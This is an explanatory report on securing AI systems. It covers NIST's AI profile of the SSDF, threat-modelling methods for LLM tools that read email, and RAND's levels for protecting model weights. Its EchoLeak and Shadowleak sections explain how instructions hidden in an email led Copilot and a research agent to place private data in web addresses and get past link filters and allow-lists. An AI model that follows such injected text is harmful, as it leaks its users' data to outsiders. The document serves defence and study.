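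The AI profile and the SSDF use the number PW.3 differently. It once covered checks on other companies' software, but NIST moved those checks elsewhere in 2021 and retired the number. The AI profile reuses it for training data, while in the draft of SSDF 1.2, PW.3.1 is still an empty entry that redirects to PO.1.3. A contract that cites "PW.3.1" should therefore also name the document.

### What the older tasks gain

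PS.1.1 already called for companies to limit access to code to the people and programs that need it. Booth and colleagues extend this to models, weights, training pipelines and reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. They recommend that people have only indirect access to weights, such as by sending questions to the model, and suggest that companies consider barring all human access. Under PS.2.1, they recommend digital signatures or cryptographic hashes for models. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

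**Training data.** Besides the new tasks, the profile adds a recommendation to PS.3.2 that a company training a model on sensitive data should decide whether to restrict the model to people who are already allowed to see that data. This would apply to the shop's assistant if the shop downloaded a model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on old support conversations that include customers' addresses. The model might repeat an address to an employee who isn't allowed to see it, and the gateway would have a rule against this only if someone had anticipated the problem.

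**Threat modelling.** PW.1.1 gains a list of threats to consider: poisoned training data, malicious or unwanted content in inputs and outputs, prompts that overload the system, supply chain attacks, information leaks, theft of weights and misconfigured data pipelines. None of the tasks mentions prompt injection, though PW.1.1 refers readers to the 2023 edition of OWASP's list, which includes it. Booth and colleagues also suggest, though only as a consideration (C), checking that no model makes significant security decisions without a person involved. In the shop, that supports having the confirmation screen for refunds.

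The profile adds no AI notes to PW.2.1, the task on design review, but makes it stricter. The SSDF accepts a review by a qualified person who was not involved in the design, by automated checks, or by both. The profile's wording calls for both.

PW.7 covers the review of human-readable code. Model weights are not readable in that sense, but PW.7.2 of the profile still recommends scanning all models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors. Scanning a model file for hidden program code is practical. However, a backdoor can also be a behaviour that the model learned in training and shows only when a certain phrase appears, and no scan can reliably rule that out. The profile's introduction states that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly, so an auditor should ask what a "clean" scan looked for.

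**Testing.** For PW.8.1, Booth and colleagues list several suitable methods, from tests of single components to red teaming. Under PW.8.2, they recommend retesting a model whenever someone retrains it or adds a data source. They set no minimum number of tests and no pass mark.

**Response.** RV.2.2 partly fills the gap in model repair that Microsoft's researchers described in 2020. An organisation should set criteria in advance for when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version, and allow for the time and money that rebuilding takes. It should also consider how it would carry on without the model. The shop's staff, for example, could go back to looking up orders by hand.

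### How much of the shop's assistant it covers

Booth and colleagues limit the profile to AI model development, which includes finding data and designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, as well as "incorporating and integrating AI models into other software". The profile excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, and most data governance beyond the security of data used in development. It addresses only cybersecurity, so privacy and bias need other guidance. Booth and colleagues treat AI-written and human-written source code alike because they assume a team will check all of it.

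The profile therefore covers all five parts of the shop's assistant while the team is building them, but it no longer applies, at least formally, once the service is running.

| Part | Tasks that apply during development | Outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The ordinary SSDF tasks for any code | Dealing with stolen staff passwords |
| Gateway | Careful handling of inputs and outputs (PW.5.1), code review (PW.7.2), testing (PW.8.2) | Enforcing usage limits and closing accounts in the live service |
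| Model server | The same, plus checks on a downloaded model before use (PW.4.4) | Keeping up the network rules that admit only the gateway |
| Weights store | Restricted access, monitoring and signatures (PS.1.1, PS.1.3) | Daily running of the live store |
| Tool | The same coding tasks, plus a person involved in significant security decisions (PW.1.1) | Managing the tool's permissions on the live order database |

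Some of the profile's recommendations also apply after launch. The recommendation to minimise direct access to models applies "regardless of where they are stored or executed", which must include a live server. RV.1.1 recommends logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs, which would achieve little if logging stopped at launch. However, PO.5.1 recommends limiting how fast people can use a model only "during model development". The profile has no separate task for rate limits on the public gateway, which are one of the main defences against copying a model by querying it.

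The profile covers the tool least well. PW.5.1 recommends logging, analysing and validating inputs and outputs, but the hidden instruction in the delivery-note attack is ordinary English and may pass any check. The profile has no recommendation on what a model's tools may do, so the team would have to use its own threat model to identify the need for the confirmation step for refunds.

### Protecting the weights, and proving it

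PS.1.3 is one of the clearer tasks, and its four recommendations are specific enough to implement: keeping weights separate from training data, monitoring them continuously, giving each account only the access it needs, and adding protections in proportion to the risk. NIST's examples of added protections include encryption, signatures, approval by more than one person, and machines with no network connection.

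For the shop's fine-tuned model, a team might build the following:

1. The weights go into their own storage area, encrypted and separate from the support conversations.
2. Only two accounts can reach it, and both belong to programs. The training job can add a new version, and the model server can read the current one.
3. Employees use the model through the gateway and have no standing access to the files. In an emergency, two named people must approve access, which expires after an hour.
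4. The release job signs each new version. The model server checks the signature before loading and refuses a file that fails.
5. The storage area records every read. An alarm goes off if any other account tries to read the weights, or if the model server's account reads them when no server is starting.

The last rule is needed because an attacker who steals the model server's credentials can get past the access list. A server normally reads the whole file once, when it starts, so a second full read without a restart is suspicious.

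An auditor will want more than a policy document. PO.3.3 tells companies to set up their tools so that they produce "artifacts", NIST's word for pieces of evidence, as work goes on. In the 2025 draft, Booth and colleagues suggest using the records that issue trackers and similar tools already keep, deciding how long to retain them, and making someone responsible for any evidence the tools can't produce. The shop could show:

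- the access list, exported on the day of the audit, with the history of every change and who approved it
- three months of read records, matched against the times the model server started
- the approval and expiry times for each emergency access
- the log of a test in which someone changed one byte in a copy of the weights and the server refused to load it
- the log of a test in which an unauthorised account tried to read the weights, with the time the alarm took to reach a person

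The two tests are the best evidence, because the first three items would look much the same if the signature check had never worked. The auditor should also ask where the read records are kept and who can delete them. The draft's examples under PO.4.2 include preventing anyone from altering or deleting such information.

PS.1.3 has no thresholds, so even complete evidence would not amount to passing the profile. NIST doesn't specify how many people may have access or how fast an alarm must arrive. An auditor can only check an organisation against the limits it chose. RAND, a US research organisation, uses the SSDF as the baseline for a more demanding specification for code that can access model weights.

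### Its standing since 2024

The profile was voluntary for companies from the start. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face welcomed it for adapting proven security practices to a new setting "instead of reinventing the wheel" (Miller, 2024, *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had commissioned the profile, on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not cancel the profile. NIST had also issued it under a 2014 law that makes the institute responsible for federal security guidelines, and in May 2026 the profile's catalogue entry did not list it as withdrawn. As of late 2026, it appears to remain valid, voluntary guidance.

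NIST is updating the SSDF, the framework on which the profile is based. A June 2025 executive order required the update, and NIST published a draft of version 1.2 on 17 December. The draft adds two practices, PO.6 on improving security processes over time and PS.4 on reliable updates, including staged releases and a way to go back to the previous version. Its list of changes includes none of the six AI tasks, so they remain only in the profile, which refers to version 1.1. NIST planned to publish the final version of 1.2 by 31 March 2026, but its project page still listed 1.1 as the final version on 13 April.

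The SSDF itself used to have some force through government purchasing. A 2022 memorandum from the White House budget office required companies that sold software to federal agencies to attest that they followed some of the SSDF's practices. The selection of practices derived from a 2021 executive order and predated the AI profile, so it never covered the AI tasks. The office's director withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), calling it "unproven and burdensome". Each agency now decides what to ask of suppliers. Agencies can still use the attestation form and the other old resources (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026).

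Steve Lipner, who helped create Microsoft's SDL and now runs the industry group SAFECode, disputed the claim that compliance was a burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he wrote that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the SSDF already and only had to declare that it did. He complained that the government had required too little of the framework. If every agency now writes its own requirements, suppliers will spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on security.

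This is persuasive because it comes from a group that speaks for suppliers, who would bear the burden. It is weaker evidence about small companies without a mature programme. Neither Vought's memorandum nor Lipner gives figures on cost or results.

### The European standard

ETSI, a European standards body, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in December 2025. The standard has 13 principles in five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, so it covers the running service that the NIST profile leaves out. It requires operators to log what users and the system do, and anyone who retires a model to securely delete the relevant data and settings.

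Two provisions would close gaps in the shop's table. The first requires a developer that offers an interface to outside customers to protect the model from attacks through it, for example by limiting the rate of access. The second, which applies directly to the refund tool, requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. However, ETSI is vaguer than NIST on weights. It says developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where weights could be confidential, but doesn't list what those protections might be.

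EN 304 223 binds only companies that claim to meet it or have agreed to do so, even though it uses the word "shall". The deadline of 30 September 2026 applied to national standards bodies, which had to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian edition, lists no directive or regulation as the standard's basis. A company can claim conformity with the standard and an assessor can test the claim, for which ETSI has separate guidance. This is the practical difference from the NIST profile, which NIST describes as a starting point and "not a checklist".

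### Voluntary and mostly unranked

In the 2025 draft of the SSDF, Booth and colleagues state that the practices "are not prioritized" and that their order in the table has no meaning. The practices are also voluntary, so an organization can easily sign up to them with little risk of falling short. A team with three weeks before launch needs to know what to do first, and it can't learn that from the SSDF.

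The framework doesn't rank its practices because software producers face different threats and their customers have different needs. Some practices don't apply to every product, such as compiler settings for a program that needs no compiler. Each organisation should therefore weigh risk, cost and feasibility. This is the right approach for a framework meant to serve power stations as well as phone apps, since a single ranking would mislead many of its users.

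The argument is weaker for a narrower field, as the AI profile shows by ranking its tasks. NIST rates 21 of them High, 22 Medium and 5 Low, as a starting point for organisations to set their own priorities. Because nearly half are rated High, the ranking helps only a little. All the tasks on access to code, data and weights are High, which seems right. The Low rating for PW.6.1, which includes the advice to consider safe file formats for models, is more doubtful. A safe format removes a danger that scanning can only try to detect, yet NIST rates scanning downloaded models for malicious content High.

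Leaving priorities to each organisation also assumes that it can judge the risks, but when Microsoft interviewed organisations in 2020, it found that few understood attacks on machine learning. Awareness has probably improved since, but a company that has never considered the theft of its weights won't rank it highly. The company also doesn't suffer all the harm from a mistake. If someone steals a model that is good at breaking into computers, many of the victims will be strangers, and the developer's risk assessment will leave them out unless the developer chooses to include them.

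A buyer can make some of the profile's recommendations binding by contract. Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that states who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest to its work. The shop could require its model supplier to sign every file under PS.2.1 and to report any retraining, and could agree to check the signatures itself.

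## Threat modelling of AI systems that read email

NIST's profile lists AI threats for companies to consider when they model the threats to a design, but it lets them choose the method. Several research groups have built threat modelling methods for AI. The evidence so far suggests that these methods work well for finding hostile input to a model but poorly for finding the possible effects of the model's output. Software that reads email is a hard test for these methods because anyone can send it text.

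In 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat modelling methods to a small company's product. A flaw that outside researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 shows why the gaps in those methods matter.

### A small company's email system

The company, which the paper doesn't name, makes market reports for its customers. Customers send emails with PDF attachments. The system runs checks on each message, such as looking for duplicates, then combines the request with the customer's records and past data and writes a report for that customer. Models from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service do some of this work, and other Microsoft services move the data and display the results.

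The data-flow diagram has ten processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two outside parties. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues count three of the processes as using a language model but analyse four: reading PDFs, processing validated emails, preparing customer records and writing reports. They leave out the other six processes and more than half of the data flows. This keeps the work manageable but excludes the dashboard that displays the results. The Copilot flaw leaked data at a similar point, where software displays a model's answer.

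The methods were chosen through a search of the research literature in June 2025. The search returned 337 papers, eight of which described suitable methods. From these, three methods designed for systems with generative AI were selected.

### How the three methods work

*Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), by researchers at the telecoms equipment maker Ericsson, presents a method for future 6G mobile networks, whose operators may offer AI to customers as a service. The analyst draws an ordinary data-flow diagram and sorts its contents into four groups: data, model, environment and process. For each group, the method lists threats based on STRIDE, with possible countermeasures.

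The AI threats on these lists come mostly from research on older kinds of model. They include model extraction (copying a model by querying it), membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) and evasion (adjusting an input so that the model mishandles it).

*ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024), short for attacks on dataset, model and input, replaces the data-flow diagram with a chart of how a team makes an AI product. The chart has ten steps, from setting requirements through training to checking the model in use. The analyst deletes the steps that don't apply and compares the rest with nine types of attack. Two target data, three target the model, and four, including prompt injection, target the model's inputs.

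Most other methods start from a list of assets, the things worth protecting. Kumar and colleagues argued that such a list helps developers and vendors but may not be best for organisations that buy AI software. They also argued that starting from known attacks makes it easier to apply current research.

**ThreatFinderAI** is a web tool that automates much of the work. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, divided the process into seven steps:

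1. The user names the most important asset and what to protect about it, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. The user draws the system in a diagram editor that has 72 symbols for AI assets.
3. The tool reads the symbols and lists the assets.
4. It looks them up in catalogues of known attacks from OWASP, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the US research organisation MITRE.
5. The user decides which of the suggested threats are relevant.
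6. The tool proposes countermeasures for those threats.
7. The user estimates how often each remaining risk might occur and what it would cost, and the tool runs 100,000 random simulations to produce a range of losses.

Von der Assen and colleagues tested the tool on the design of a healthcare platform. Four experts first worked without it and listed 44 threats. Seven people with no security background then used the tool on the same design. Its catalogue held 96 threats, including all 44 from the experts, so the participants only had to recognise the relevant ones on a list. Four of them, including a pharmacist, identified every relevant threat. The paper doesn't report how many irrelevant threats the participants also picked.

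A second trial shows how the method can go wrong. A legal advisory firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters using its customer data and case files from another company. The firm chose customer data as the key asset and confidentiality as the goal. The tool found ten assets and narrowed them to four on that basis. The participants then set aside the case files, because files from a third party were not critical to the firm. The three threats that remained at the end all concerned leaks of sensitive material, and none was prompt injection.

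Prompt injection gets in through text from third parties. Asking what is valuable is a sensible way to decide what to protect, but a team that does this can easily overlook a hostile document, because it has no value to the firm.

The cost estimates also need caution. The participants expected up to five incidents of lost customers in ten years, each costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs. The tool's middle estimate was 1.8 million francs, more than twice the product of the midpoints of those two ranges.

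### What the methods found and missed

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared the results with the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM (large language model) applications and counted the categories from that list that each method had raised for the email system.

| OWASP category | What it covers | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Input text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
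| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Private data or technical details in a model's output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Supply chain | Weak or altered models and components from other companies | No | No | No |
| 4. Data and model poisoning | Tampering with data or a model to change its behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Improper output handling | Software that uses a model's output without checking it | No | No | No |
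| 6. Excessive agency | A model with more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | No | No | No |
| 7. System prompt leakage | Disclosure of the developers' standing instructions | No | No | No |
| 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical index that some systems use to find documents | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 9. Misinformation | False output that people rely on | No | No | No |
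| 10. Unbounded consumption | Requests that use up computing power or money | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "No" means the researchers named no process or data flow at risk. They describe coverage of the weaker areas as "limited or absent" and define no partial score, so the safest reading is that all five categories with three "No" entries were missed.

The most serious gap in AI-as-a-Service is its omission of prompt injection, since the company feeds its customers' emails to a model. The gap is partly due to naming, because the method includes evasion, and a crafted email is also an input that changes a model's behaviour. The researchers avoided doubtful matches, so they didn't count evasion as prompt injection. The name still affects the fix, because a team worried about evasion would try to make the model harder to fool, whereas a team worried about prompt injection should also limit the actions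 that the model's output can trigger.

Similarly, the "Yes" entries for sensitive information in AI-as-a-Service and ADMIn mostly refer to someone recovering training data by querying the model. A company that rents its models has more reason to worry that one customer's records will appear in another customer's report.

The supply chain gap is surprising, because the company's model, workflow software and dashboards all come from Microsoft. None of the three methods has symbols or threat lists for outside libraries and similar components of AI systems. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes a method with a separate step for working out what an attacker could do to assets that the product inherits from suppliers.

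To do that, the team needs to know what the suppliers provide. A No Starch Press chapter on AI threat modelling describes one aid, the AI bill of materials, an inventory of a system's components. The inventory doesn't show how well those components are protected, though. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) urge suppliers to publish their threat models so that buyers can see which attacks a product withstands and which they must handle themselves. The email company could then check whether its model provider expects customers to screen incoming messages.

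As long as the system prompt contains no passwords, its leakage is much less dangerous than excessive agency and improper output handling, which can let misleading text trigger a payment, a deletion or a data leak.

The researchers didn't apply plain STRIDE to the same system as a baseline, so their results can't show how much the AI-specific methods add. The comparison also slightly favours ThreatFinderAI, because one of the catalogues it searches comes from OWASP. A "Yes" shows only that a method raised a category somewhere, not that a team would have found a particular flaw and fixed it.

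### What the developers thought

Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the three analyses and rated each method on seven criteria, using a six-point scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven, and did particularly well on finding AI threats and on the effort it would take. All three methods scored lowest on threats that depend on human behaviour, such as staff trusting a model's output too readily.

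The developers also rated AI-as-a-Service above ADMIn for finding important threats and for finding ones they would otherwise have missed. This is odd, because prompt injection wasn't among the threats found with AI-as-a-Service, and the developers consistently named it among the most valuable threats in the report. One developer called it "a real eye-opener". Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn was rated lower because one of its three main parts covers attacks on models, and the company doesn't develop models. They also thought the other two methods had more detailed catalogues.

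If so, the result counts against Kumar and colleagues' argument that an attack-based method suits buyers better. Most of ADMIn's ten steps describe making a model, and a buyer has to delete those steps.

The survey is weak evidence for any ranking of the methods. Its seven respondents came from one team and judged the methods from a report without using them, so their effort ratings are guesses. The study also covers only one system, and other researchers might have matched the threats to OWASP's categories differently.

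To help them adopt a method, the developers asked for templates or checklists, a short training session, a named owner for the work, and a link to the ticket system they already use. They also valued automation, and newer tools offer more of it. For example, *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft a list of privacy threats for each flow in a diagram.

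### Two methods called STRIDE-AI

Two unrelated methods share the name STRIDE-AI, and neither was among the three that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested. Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani published one of them in 2021. Díaz Ferreyra's team found it in their literature search but passed over it because it targets traditional machine learning.

Mauri and Damiani borrowed failure modes and effects analysis from engineering. The analyst takes each asset used in making and running a model, such as the training data, and lists the ways it could fail. The analyst then matches each failure to the security property it would break and the corresponding STRIDE threat. If someone changes the labels in a training set, for example, the data loses its integrity and the threat is tampering. Von der Assen and colleagues criticised the method because an expert must do all the matching by hand and because its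 evaluation involved one use case and no users.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, took a different approach and gave each STRIDE threat an AI counterpart:

- spoofing becomes impersonating a trusted model service
- tampering becomes poisoning data or a model
- repudiation becomes losing track of where an output came from
- information disclosure becomes recovering training data through queries
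- denial of service becomes exhausting the computing power that a model needs
- elevation of privilege becomes getting a model to ignore its safety training

The new list is easy to remember, but a team that used only that list would miss ordinary threats. It covers impersonating a model service and recovering training data, but not logging in with a stolen password or reading the server's logs. The team should therefore use it alongside plain STRIDE.

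The threat list is part of a six-phase assessment, from defining the scope to reporting the repairs. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the assessment on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They identified prompt injection through those emails as a likely threat. They then ran each of 50 hostile prompts three times, because a model's answers vary. Of these attempts, 80 percent succeeded.

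After two repairs, the chatbot's code removed markup from retrieved documents and put markers around each email to show that it was only an email. After these changes, 15 percent of all attempted attacks succeeded. The success rate for instructions hidden in retrieved documents fell from 75 to 10 percent.

That is a large improvement, but 10 percent is still far too high when a stranger can send the system a thousand emails. The paper also reports no test in which attackers knew about the markers and tried to get around them. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rated the remaining risk as medium and wrote that no current measure fully eliminates prompt injection.

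### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could extract this material by sending an employee one email. The team named the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, described the attack for Aim Labs. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to click on anything the attacker sends, though the victim does have to use Copilot. When the victim asks a question, Copilot searches for relevant material, and if it finds the attacker's email, the email's text goes into the model's input. The data then crosses several trust boundaries on its way out.

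| Trust boundary | What crossed it | Microsoft's safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sender and model input | Instructions in an ordinary-looking email | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | The instructions looked like a message to the human reader |
| Outside text and private data within the input | The email's influence over what the model did with private data | No effective separation | The model processes both as one text |
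| Model and the employee's screen | An answer with private data inside a web address | A filter that removes outside links | The filter didn't recognise every way of writing a link |
| Employee's browser and the internet | An automatic request to that address | A list of sites the browser may contact | A Microsoft service on the list would pass requests on to other sites |

Ravia calls the second crossing, in which text from someone without access to private data directs the model to that data, an "LLM scope violation". Similarly, in ordinary computing, a program with few rights can get one with more rights to act for it.

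The last two failures are ordinary web flaws. A tester could have found both without running the model, by giving the filter every valid form of link and checking which approved services would fetch an outside address. Microsoft's entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a public record of the flaw, also classifies it as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. OWASP calls this improper output handling, and none of the three methods raised it for the email system.

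Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw of its kind in a major AI product, but software developer Simon Willison described it in a blog post as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out.

In July 2024, six months before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, Microsoft fixed a similar flaw in Copilot. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), someone had reported in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot gather sensitive data from a user's inbox and put it in a link. The data left only if the victim clicked the link.

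Microsoft had therefore anticipated the threat and built safeguards at three of the four boundaries. EchoLeak looks more like a failure of verification than of threat modelling. During verification, testers should assume that the classifier has missed something and check whether the later safeguards hold without it. The response stage may have fallen short as well, since the 2024 flaw was a good reason to look for other ways that an answer could leak data.

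### The repair

Microsoft began its repairs by April 2025 and completed them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

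Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the fix from public sources. They write that Copilot now removes certain links and images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. The first change blocks known attack routes. The second addresses the cause more directly, because an email that never enters the model's input can't influence the answer, but an assistant that ignores outside email is much less useful.

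Reddy and Gujral also rated eight possible defences against each part of the attack. They ran no experiments, so the ratings are their judgement, and some conflict with their text. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, but they rate relying on internal sources by default as unable to stop the automatic leak. The claim in the text is more convincing if the rule has no exceptions. They rate strict limits on the addresses a browser may contact highly, and these limits work even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

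Limits in the browser don't stop requests that come from elsewhere. In June 2025 researchers reported a similar flaw, Shadowleak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a Gmail account. Instructions hidden in an email could make the research agent search the inbox and visit a web address that contained what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the service, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might show no trace of it. The service had a fix in place by early August.

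Microsoft has since disclosed more flaws that could leak information from Microsoft 365 Copilot. *CVE-2026-42824* describes one as command injection, and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* attributes another to the broader fault of failing to neutralise special elements. Microsoft had fully dealt with both by the time it published the notices. These labels are too general to show that either flaw involved a hostile email, but they suggest that the handling of text between Copilot's components remains a weak point.

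### Which steps the three methods would have flagged

No one has published an analysis of Copilot with these three methods, but their results on the email system allow a reasonable guess.

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI would probably have flagged the arrival of the hostile email, since both listed prompt injection as a threat to every process that used a model. An analyst using AI-as-a-Service might have identified this threat by considering evasion attacks.

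Any of the three would have alerted the team to the risk to sensitive information, but two would have focused it on the wrong data. AI-as-a-Service and ADMIn are mostly concerned with training data, whereas EchoLeak exposed documents that Copilot had just retrieved. ThreatFinderAI is more relevant. In the law firm's trial, its suggestions included filtering sensitive fields out of the output and having a person review each letter. Filtering might have helped Copilot's users, but review by the employee would have come too late because the browser sends its request as soon as the answer appears on the screen.

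Probably none of the three would have flagged the link filter or the list of approved sites. Plain STRIDE could have, if the diagram had included an arrow from the employee's browser to the outside world, but engineers usually leave out data flows they didn't intend. A team can find such flows by asking what each piece of software that receives a model's output will do with it automatically.

Ravia makes a related argument for narrower threat categories. "Buffer overflow" covers many kinds of memory error, and engineers could design a specific defence against one kind, the stack overflow, only once it had its own name. "Prompt injection" may be too broad in the same way, since it covers both a user who coaxes a chatbot into swearing and a stranger who reads a company's files. Aim sells a product to block scope violations, so it gains if the term catches on, but the distinction is still useful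 for drawing trust boundaries.

### A STRIDE pass over the shop's gateway

The shop's assistant doesn't read email, but customers' delivery notes enter its model's input in much the same way. A reviewer who goes through STRIDE for the gateway might write down the following:

| Threat | Example at the gateway | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger logs in with an employee's stolen password | A second proof of identity at login |
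| Tampering | Someone raises the usage limits without permission | Approval and a log entry for every change of settings |
| Repudiation | An employee denies having confirmed a refund | Personal accounts and a record of each confirmation |
| Information disclosure | Staff with no need to see them read the logged questions | Encrypted logs with few readers |
| Denial of service | One account sends thousands of very long questions | Limits on the number and length of questions |
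| Elevation of privilege | A support employee opens the administrator's functions | A check of the user's role on every request |

STRIDE is enough to find the repudiation threat, because the AI model changes neither the threat nor the fix. Suppose the support desk shares one account. The log shows that somebody at the desk confirmed a £900 refund, but not who. The reviewer only has to ask whether a person could deny the action to see that each person at the desk needs their own account.

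The answers that the gateway returns to the employee are harder to review. A customer may have written a delivery note that instructs the model to put details from other orders in the conversation into a web address, and the employee's browser may contact that address as soon as it displays the answer. A reviewer using STRIDE can miss this threat because STRIDE prompts them to check whether someone could read or change an answer in transit, and the connection is encrypted.

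With STRIDE, a reviewer can classify the result as information disclosure but has no reason to ask who influenced the wording of an answer from the company's own server. OWASP's prompt injection category raises that question, and its improper output handling category raises the question of what the browser will do with the answer.

The shop can have the client display answers as plain text. It can also check that nothing on its own server forwards requests elsewhere, then allow the browser to load images only from that server. A tester can then switch off the model, send the client an invented answer containing an outside address, and confirm that the browser doesn't contact that address.

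## RAND's specification for code that can reach model weights

Threat modelling leaves each team to work out its own safeguards, but the research organisation RAND has already worked out many of those needed for model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists measures from password rules to armed guards. The most useful part for software engineers is a choice of three designs for the code through which people use the weights. The designs are sound, but one of the limits RAND suggests for them would let fifty accounts copy a large model in about five months.

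### Five levels of attacker

Whoever steals a model's weights gets the result of the whole training effort. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, while running such a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Weights are also easier to guard than a company's other secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture but not its weights, which fill a terabyte or more for the largest models, and most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights freely.

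RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and collected about 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before. A company at any level must also meet the requirements of all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions for code that can reach the weights |
|---|---|---|
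| 1 | Amateurs | Access for relevant staff only, and a log of who used the weights |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | The code counts as sensitive, the team follows the SSDF, and an outside firm tests the system |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Hardened interfaces, two approvers for code changes, continuous penetration tests |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | A wait of at least 24 hours before code changes, and limits on output built into hardware |
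| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special devices that cannot output the weights |

RAND offers these measures as benchmarks to inform security teams, and nobody certifies companies against them. But they are much more specific than the SSDF. RAND made them specific because organisations that set their own requirements can reach "wildly different conceptions of what is needed", which is a problem when a theft would harm outsiders. The same criticism applies to NIST's AI profile, because an auditor using it can only hold a company to the limits the company chose.

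The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 and argued over details of level 3. They disagreed about the fundamentals of levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

### Who may change the code

From level 2 upwards, RAND treats three things as sensitive: direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. In the shop's assistant, the sensitive code and configuration include the model server, the signature check it runs before loading a model, and the list of accounts that may read the weights store, but not the page in the employee's browser.

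An attacker who can change the model server's code doesn't need permission to read the weights, because the server already has it. One added line could copy the weights somewhere else. The access rules on the weights store are therefore only as strong as the rules for changing the program that reads from it.

The level 2 rules are fairly ordinary. An engineer must work from the internal network and confirm their identity with a hardware key, either for every interaction or whenever a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last confirmation. The system records each interaction in a log that nobody can edit. The team must follow the SSDF, and an accredited outside firm must attack the system before the company may consider it secure.

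At level 3, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this rule. Typical ways to bypass it are using a "force submit" button in the review tool and editing the files directly, outside the tool. A tester can check for both in an afternoon. Engineers must also renew their access permissions periodically.

The code that accesses the weights should also be small, offer only simple functions and use as little outside code as possible. This is demanding because machine learning software usually relies on many outside libraries. RAND expected popular machine learning platforms to fail the strict review it wants at level 4, and expected that securing or replacing them would take "a very significant effort".

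Penetration testing at level 3 is continuous and focuses on the interface to the weights. An outside team of elite testers also gets the design, the source code and employees' credentials, so it can start with the access a disloyal employee would have. RAND calls for two independent layers of defence, each tested separately, and counts the failure of either as a failure of the whole.

At level 4, RAND requires at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the weight interface and putting it into the code, so that other people have time to see it and block it. RAND adds this wait because two approvers are little help against an attacker who has taken over two employees' laptops and uses one to propose a change at night and the other to approve it. The wait also delays urgent repairs, though it fits within the seven days that RAND allows at level 3 for installing critical updates on live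 systems. It only helps if someone checks the queue, so a team should assign that job, including at weekends.

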